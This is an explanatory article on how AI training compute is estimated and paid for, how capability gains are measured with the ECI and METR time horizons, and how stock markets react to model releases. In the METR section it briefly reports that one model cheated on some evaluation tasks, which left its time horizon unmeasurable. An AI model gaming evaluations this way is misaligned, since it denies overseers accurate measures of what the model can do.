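# AI training compute, capability gains and how markets respond to them

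## The chain from a training budget to a share price

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making an AI model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them about 3.5-fold. Developers spend more because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Investors follow these developments because shares in chip makers, cloud companies and software firms can move on the day a strong new model appears, though such a move doesn't necessarily reflect the quality of the technology.

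Whether that reading is sound depends on a chain of cause and effect that runs from a training budget to computation, then to model capability, and finally to a share price. The terms needed to follow it come about equally from computer science and finance.

### Training a model and using it

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The input and output are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights start out random, so the output is random at first. In training, a computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

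The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge body of data, which for a language model means repeatedly predicting the next token. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers may train the model further on chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. The rewards can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right.

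Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer questions or carry out tasks. A single answer costs very little compared with a training run, but the total cost of all the answers is large. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can write more of them. A developer can therefore raise a test score by using more computation on each answer, without a larger training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. An investor who infers a bigger pre-training run from a better score may be wrong.

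### Counting the computation

Training compute is measured in FLOP. Our World in Data (2025) defines a FLOP as one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip.

For most language models a short rule gives the total:

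training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the network processes the token by multiplying a number by each weight and adding the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much computation, so it adds four operations.

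Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built at DeepMind.

The total can also be estimated from the hardware used. The European Commission (2025) needs such estimates because EU law attaches duties to models above certain compute thresholds. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips reach. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts this share, called utilisation, at around 30–50% for large training runs. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would need 47 years for the Chinchilla-sized run above, and a thousand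 would need about 17 days.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule of six by counting the operations in detail for models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's estimate. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reports a ratio of 1.20 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. An error of a fifth hardly matters when budgets grow fivefold a year. Using the wrong parameter count causes larger errors. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any given token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

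Compute for reinforcement learning has to be calculated separately, because the model must generate answers before it can be trained on them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about ten operations per parameter per generated token: two for the forward pass that generates the answers, two for running them through a reference copy of the model, and the usual six for the update. Generation also uses less of the chips' capacity than pre-training does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, therefore assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, so the same number of FLOP costs more than in pre-training.

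### What a share price contains

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. In the standard theory, as the Nobel Prize (2013) background paper on asset prices describes it, an asset is worth the payments investors expect from it, with distant payments counting for less than near ones. If profits all go to shareholders, then

price = sum over future years t of: expected profit in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t

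where r is the discount rate, the annual return that investors require. At a rate of 8%, $10 due in ten years is worth $4.63 today. A company that investors expect to earn $10 a share every year, indefinitely, is worth 10 ÷ 0.08, or $125 a share.

Now suppose this company is training a new model which, if it works, will raise profits to $11 a share. Success would make the share worth $137.50. If investors already think success is 80% likely, the share trades at $135 before the announcement (0.8 × 137.50 + 0.2 × 125). If the company then announces that the model works, the price rises by less than 2%. If it announces a failure, the price falls by more than 7%. If nobody had expected the success, the price would have risen by 10%. The size of the move depends on how much the news surprises investors as well as on the size of the achievement.

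In 1981 the economist Robert Shiller compared two US share indices with the present value of the payments that shareholders later received. Prices swung far more than the payments seemed to justify. A VoxEU column on this work notes that the comparison depends on assuming a constant discount rate. One reply to Shiller is that the required return does change, and a rise in r from 8% to 9% is enough to cut the $125 share to $111 without any news about profits. Another is that investors get carried away. In either case, a share can move on the day of a model release for reasons unrelated to the model.

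Investors usually calculate r by adding an allowance for risk to the return on government bonds. A bond is a tradable loan with fixed payments, so a buyer who pays more for it earns a lower annual return, or yield. In an example from FINRA's *Bond Yield and Return*, a $1,000 bond that pays $45 a year yields 4.5%, and if its price rises to $1,030, the yield falls to 4.37%. This is a fall of 13 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

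### Four claims that the usual story runs together

The usual story is that companies spend more, models get better, and share prices rise to match. It joins four separate claims:

1. Spending buys compute.
2. Compute buys ability.
3. Announcements reveal ability.
4. Prices respond in proportion.

"In proportion" most sensibly means that, for a given company, a bigger surprise about ability produces a correspondingly bigger change in share price. It can't mean that every improvement moves every share by the same amount.

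If a hypothetical listed AI developer, Halden, doubles its compute budget from $200 million to $400 million, it may not get twice the compute. If the rental price of chips rises by 30%, the doubled budget buys only 54% more chip time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports a price increase of roughly that size for early 2026. Much of the chip time may also go to work other than training the final model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on things like experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but in each case final training runs took a minority of the spending.

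Suppose Halden finds its chips anyway and doubles the compute in its final run. Its engineers use all the extra compute to train a network twice the size on the same text as before, and the new model is barely better than the old one. Something similar happened with DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, a network a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

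Suppose instead that Halden gets the balance right. Its new model can finish programming jobs that take a person two days, where the old one went wrong after a few hours. But the launch announcement leads with an exam on which the old model scored 94% and the new one scores 95%, so almost nobody outside the company can see how much ability the compute has added. Exams can also overstate ability, because a model can score well from memory if the questions were in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this data contamination and notes that most developers do not currently track or disclose it. The report also describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in controlled tests and worse in real use.

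Finally, suppose Halden publishes the two-day jobs and outside testers confirm them. The announcement now reveals the model's ability accurately, but the share price depends on profit, and the shares fall 7%. Perhaps investors had expected three-day jobs, or perhaps a rival released an equally good model the same week, so that both companies will have to cut their prices and their customers will benefit.

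Someone who sees only the 7% fall can't tell which of these things happened. A rise in price doesn't establish the earlier claims either, since shares in Halden's chip supplier may well rise on the day Halden announces its budget, months before there is a model to test.

### Who makes what

The supply chain starts with the companies that design AI chips. Nvidia is the largest and sells graphics processing units (GPUs) to almost everyone. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, with help from Broadcom, which shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Amazon's line is called Trainium. Few designers own factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of the advanced chips for all three companies, so its revenue depends less on whose design sells best than on total demand for chips.

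Cloud companies buy the chips, put them in data centers and rent out time on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the biggest, and others include Oracle and the specialist CoreWeave. Their customers include the model developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. A surge in demand for AI therefore means a larger bill for OpenAI and, in part, more income for Amazon. Developers can also become suppliers. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent an entire data center to its competitor Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chip sales therefore also depend on many buyers who are not training frontier models, including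 companies that use AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

Some of the most important developers have been hard to invest in directly. MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but in March Denain and Wu were still waiting for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to go public. For most of the period since ChatGPT appeared, stock-market investors impressed by a new OpenAI model could only invest indirectly, by buying shares in companies such as Microsoft or Nvidia. The evidence on market reactions comes largely from these indirect investments.

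The last group sells products and services that AI might come to provide more cheaply, such as business software, translation, tutoring and call-centre work. For these companies a better model may be bad news, or good news if they can use it to cut their own costs. Alphabet, Google's parent, belongs to every group, since it designs chips, rents out computing power, develops frontier models and owns a search engine that chatbots might displace. A move in its share price on the day a rival releases a model combines all of these effects.

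## How investment becomes training compute

When Amazon fills a data center with AI chips, it records the cost as capital spending, which is money spent on assets that last for years. When Anthropic rents those chips to train a model, it records the rent as an operating expense. The cost of the chips can be dozens of times the rent for a training run, because the run uses them for only weeks or months, while Amazon pays for their whole working life.

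### From a data center to a FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capital cost of $35 billion, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100s. Many of its chips are Amazon's own Trainiums, so the last figure is in "H100-equivalents", a unit that converts other chips according to their peak speed.

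The table follows one H100-equivalent through a 100-day training run, assuming 40% utilisation, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a working life of five years. Five years is also the term of the newest leases in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

| Step | Calculation | Per H100-equivalent |
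|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, with building | $35 billion ÷ 700,000 | $50,000 |
| Working speed | 989 trillion FLOP per second × 40% | 396 trillion FLOP per second |
| Work done in 100 days | 396 trillion × 8.64 million seconds | 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Share of purchase price used up | $50,000 × 100 days ÷ 1,825 days | $2,740 |
| Electricity | 1.57 kilowatts × 2,400 hours × $0.08 | $300 |

The run costs about $3,040 per H100-equivalent, so a dollar buys about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published figures is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At this rate it would cost about $450 million and could be finished at New Carlisle in three weeks. Utilisation is the least certain input. At 50%, the cost would fall to about $360 million, and at 30% it would rise to $590 million.

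*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost, or $40,000 of the $50,000 here. Electricity is only a tenth of the cost of the run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar proportion for a typical one-gigawatt site, which costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

The calculation leaves out salaries. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that AI chips and staff were the two largest expenses for models such as GPT-4, at tens of millions of dollars each. Server components made up 15–22% of the total, the network linking the chips 9–13% and energy 2–6%.

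Developers who rent chips get less compute for their money, because the owner wants a profit. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from around 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. If the average was about a million, OpenAI paid roughly $1.80 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with about $1.27 based on the New Carlisle figures.

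### More chips, longer runs, better chips

Training compute grows fivefold a year (Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is four to six) while training costs grow 3.5-fold, which suggests that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year. That is close to Epoch AI's direct measurement of chip performance per dollar, which has grown by 49% a year since 2023. But the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a developer that bought its chips before the switch got little of the benefit.

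In a separate analysis, Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018, which averaged 4.2-fold a year across a broader set of leading models. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. (The three factors multiply to 3.6 rather than 4.2 because Epoch AI's data for some models are incomplete.) Utilisation may have improved too, by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left it out.

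Longer runs can't keep contributing a third of the growth in training compute. A developer that starts a run today commits itself to today's methods and mostly to today's chips. If the run goes on long enough, a rival that waited for better ones will overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that this makes runs of more than about nine months uneconomic, and that frontier developers will reach the limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If it stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, growth in compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. To keep up the trend, developers would have to add chips faster, which costs more.

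The evidence for all these trends is thin for the newest models, because developers rarely disclose training compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and someone has probably trained a larger model since.

The size of data centers limits how much compute a training run can use. The largest known data center is xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. On the assumptions used above, the whole site could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or ten times the Grok 4 run. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. But capacity is weak evidence of how much compute went into any particular model, because an owner may not use the whole site for its own training. xAI, for example, has agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

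Estimates of a whole company's compute are also imprecise. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, Google DeepMind may have had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

### What the capital-spending totals include

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). These plans total up to $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025.

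These are the figures people usually quote for how much the world is investing in AI, and they are a poor guide to how much it invests in training. Part of the money never becomes computation in the year the companies spend it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of it pays for data center leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some for maintaining existing systems. Of the spending that does buy working chips, much goes to other uses:

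- Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers and also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind, which trains Gemini, uses slightly under half of the company's total.
- At Meta, outside estimates for mid-2025 split the compute about evenly between frontier AI and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta has since moved towards frontier AI, but by how much is unclear.

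The developers that spend the most on training can have little capital spending of their own. Anthropic's was $482 million in the first half of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that figure from the prospectus for the same six months. Most of the hardware behind that expense appears as capital spending in the accounts of Amazon, Google and other suppliers. Adding Anthropic's compute expense to Amazon's capital spending therefore counts some of the same chips twice.

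For the same reason, a developer's compute can grow faster than the industry's capital spending. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share grew. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Beyond that point they could grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

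### Experiments, final runs and inference

A developer's own compute spending is a better starting point, though most of it doesn't go to final training runs either. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 10% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, excluding inference, and that experiments and other research work made up the rest.

According to Epoch AI estimates charted in Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, MiniMax spent $0.14 billion on research compute and $0.04 billion on inference, while Z.ai spent $0.18 billion and $0.01 billion. If these estimates and Denain and Wu's cover comparable periods, Denain and Wu's shares of 12% and 23% of research compute imply that final runs took about 9% of all compute spending at MiniMax and 22% at Z.ai.

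No such estimate of final training runs exists for Anthropic. If these runs took 10–23% of the $4.1 billion it spent on research compute in 2025, as at the other companies, they would have cost $0.4–0.9 billion, or 6–14% of its combined $6.8 billion spending on research and inference.

Epoch AI worked out the Anthropic figures from reporting by The Information, a technology news site, before the prospectus came out. The company's accounts now allow a partial check. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports compute and infrastructure expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. To reach Epoch AI's total, Anthropic would have had to spend about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is plausible after roughly $2 billion in the third. The check supports the total but can't confirm how it was split between research and inference.

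The accounts are more useful for showing how fast the expense is rising. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. Sacra cautions that this expense covers more than serving customers, so it doesn't measure inference or training alone. The threefold rise in cost also doesn't mean Anthropic got three times the compute, because it paid higher prices for some of it. Anthropic attributed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which it bought at a premium because it needed capacity quickly.

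### The delay between an order and a model

Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing the chips then took around three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Even small delays matter because the stock of chips is growing so quickly. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go into service, or 12 million if they take two.

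Suppose a company commits to paying for a gigawatt data center in January 2024. The building is ready in early 2026 and the chips are running by spring. A six-month pre-training run ends in the autumn. Post-training and safety tests then delay the model's release until the end of 2026 or later, about three years after the company committed the money.

Most of the spending comes well after the decision to invest, because the equipment makes up most of the cost and goes in last. A developer can skip construction by renting an existing site, as Anthropic did with xAI's Colossus 1. The lag to correct for therefore varies. It may be a few months for rented chips, about a year for newly bought ones and three years for a new site.

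The delay between spending and training makes it misleading to compare a year's spending with the same year's models. The largest cloud companies have been increasing capital spending by about 70% a year. If the models of 2026 depend on money spent a year earlier, dividing their gains by 2026 spending understates the gain per dollar by a factor of 1.7. With a two-year lag, the factor is almost three. If spending fell, the same calculation would overstate the gain per dollar, because new models would still benefit from earlier purchases. Epoch AI notes that even flat capital spending would add to the world's stock of AI compute for years. Comparing models with the chips in service during their training avoids most of this problem.

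Announced commitments are even further from current training. Forlini counts between $542 billion and $567 billion of commitments in Anthropic's prospectus. Of this, $417 billion is for contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years, and the rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Tully gets $630 billion from seven contracts, 70% of which cannot be cancelled, and Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, gets about $800 billion. All three use the prospectus but group its contracts differently. Lenders carry part of the risk, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. On any of these counts, much of the money will pay for chips that have not been made yet, to train and run models still to be designed.

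## How capability gains are measured and what counts as a jump

The usual way to compare two AI models is to give both the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish them. A new benchmark can also be so hard that every model fails. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both problems. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The company's later o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

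### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues borrowed their solution from school testing, where examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers as long as the papers have enough pupils in common. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

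When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

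The same formula can place models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose one model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 20% on a new, harder benchmark with a slope of 0.1. The first score implies that the model's capability is about 150, and the second then implies that the new benchmark's difficulty is about 164. A later model that scores 40% on the new benchmark has an estimated capability of about 160, ten points above the first, even though it was never tested on ARC-AGI. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

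The formula also shows why benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The later model should score about 95% on ARC-AGI, where an extra ECI point adds only one percentage point to the score, compared with five in the middle of the range. If a few faulty questions shift the score by two percentage points, the capability estimate moves by less than half an ECI point in the middle and by two ECI points near the top.

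The scale's zero and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the gaps between models are meaningful.

A single capability score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. There are exceptions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on one that involves interpreting images. Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that nobody has a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of extra ability, as one degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Epoch AI says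 that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 on the ECI is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If Lewis is right, the ECI can still rank models, but claims about the speed of progress partly reflect the choice of benchmarks.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the statistical model behind the ECI. The old method found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the scores, and estimated the uncertainty by refitting to resampled data. The new method is Bayesian. It starts with almost no assumption about any AI model's capability, then weights every combination of values by how well it accounts for the scores, allowing some benchmarks to be noisier than others. This produces many plausible versions of the whole scale. An AI model's ECI is its average across these versions, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Because every version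 includes all the AI models, two of them can also be compared by counting how often one ranks above the other, which is better than checking whether their intervals overlap.

The best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record at 174, ahead of the previous best of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score of 174 a week later.

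### Tasks measured in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time, which is easier to picture than an ECI score. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve of the same shape as the ECI's, with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty. The model's time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

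If each halving of task length added 0.6 to the exponent in the formula, a hypothetical model with a four-hour time horizon would succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability would be only 48 minutes. The four hours refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them much faster. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that anyone could safely leave the model alone with half a day's work.

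METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at about seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a current doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It also reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks.

The new tasks were overdue, since only five of the 228 tasks in the old set took people 16 hours or longer (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). When METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the 12-hour figure literally. GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated on some tasks. METR endorsed none of its three estimates for that model, which were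 about 11 hours if the cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as success.

The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the successful human attempts at each task and estimates the time for tasks where nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for this uncertainty. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate.

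Horizons depend on the tasks used to measure them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to WeirdML and puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, three times METR's figure, with a doubling time of about five months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data from real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, but it is still a good reason not to assume that "27 hours" applies to jobs in general.

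### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, using the breakpoint date that left the smallest errors. For the best models' ECI, that date was April 2024, and the later line was 1.95 times as steep as the earlier one. Epoch AI reported this as an increase from about 8 points a year to about 15 on the published scale.

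By itself this is weak evidence. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, and when Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. The result on real data also fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a harder test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The curves included a single straight line, a line with a breakpoint, an exponential and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The breakpoint curve allowed a bend only if the improvement in fit outweighed a penalty for the added complexity. Epoch AI then fitted each curve to the early data alone, checked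 how well it predicted the following six months, added the next AI model to the data and repeated. Curves that bend only to fit noise tend to predict later data poorly.

On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines rather than a single one, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact size. The speed-up coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, though how much of it comes from compute is a separate question.

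WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

None of the four measures covers much outside programming and mathematics. Work in both fields can be checked automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, so one would expect the largest gains there. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for particular fields, but *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the scoring method doesn't allow comparisons of long-term progress between fields. It is unknown whether progress has sped up as much in areas such as legal advice or management.

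### A working definition of a jump

Companies call almost every release a leap. A stricter definition is that a jump is a gain above the prior trend that is larger than measurement error. In symbols, if the earlier models follow the line a + b × t, the excess of a new model released at time t is

excess = measured capability − (a + b × t)

and the release is a jump if the excess is too big to put down to error in the scores or to the usual scatter around the line. Epoch AI publishes the necessary ranges for the ECI. They show where the next record-setting model should fall, with 90% probability, if the trend continues.

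| Model | Released | ECI | Trend used | Expected ECI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | Non-reasoning models | 132.6 (127.3–137.7) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Non-reasoning models | 134.3 (129.0–139.2) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | Reasoning models | 160.1 (157.2–164.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | Reasoning models | 167.9 (164.4–173.9) |

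By this standard, o1 was a jump. Its score was eight points above the trend line, and even the bottom of its 90% interval, 140.9, was above the range. The first reasoning model to set a record, o1-mini, was not clearly a jump, so an observer in September 2024 could reasonably have waited for more evidence. GPT-5.5 Pro set a record but was close to the trend.

Claude Fable 5.2 is a borderline case. It scored six points above the line, about five months of progress at the usual rate, but only just reached the edge of the range. Epoch AI calculated that range from its September data, before it changed its method. Globaia, which republishes the index, now lists the original GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in the September data, so the scale may have shifted enough to matter.

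A jump is also different from a steeper trend, because a jump adds a fixed amount and a steeper trend keeps adding. The two look alike at first, but the difference matters for forecasts. METR had access to unreleased models for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fitted about as well. There are too few models to tell which account is right, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

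### Large steps on a steady trend

Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer from earlier, steadily improves its models by 14 points a year but releases one only every January. None of these releases is a jump, even though each looks much better than the last, because they all fall on the trend line. If Halden released a model in July at the level expected for the following January, it would be seven points above the line and would probably count as a jump.

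When releases are frequent, most changes of leader on the ECI are too small to tell apart from measurement error. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while later leaders have lasted a median of seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the index rises about two points in seven weeks, but the 90% interval for a recent record holder is around six points wide. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, similarly observed that progress in time horizons in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate but included no very large jumps, even though several training runs were much bigger than GPT-4's.

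Whether a score counts as a jump can also depend on which trend it is compared with. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. That was about four points above a line through Moonshot's five previous models in Epoch AI's data, and six points below the trend for the world's best models.

### Leaps that come from the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It calls such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that the suddenness often came from how the tasks were scored.

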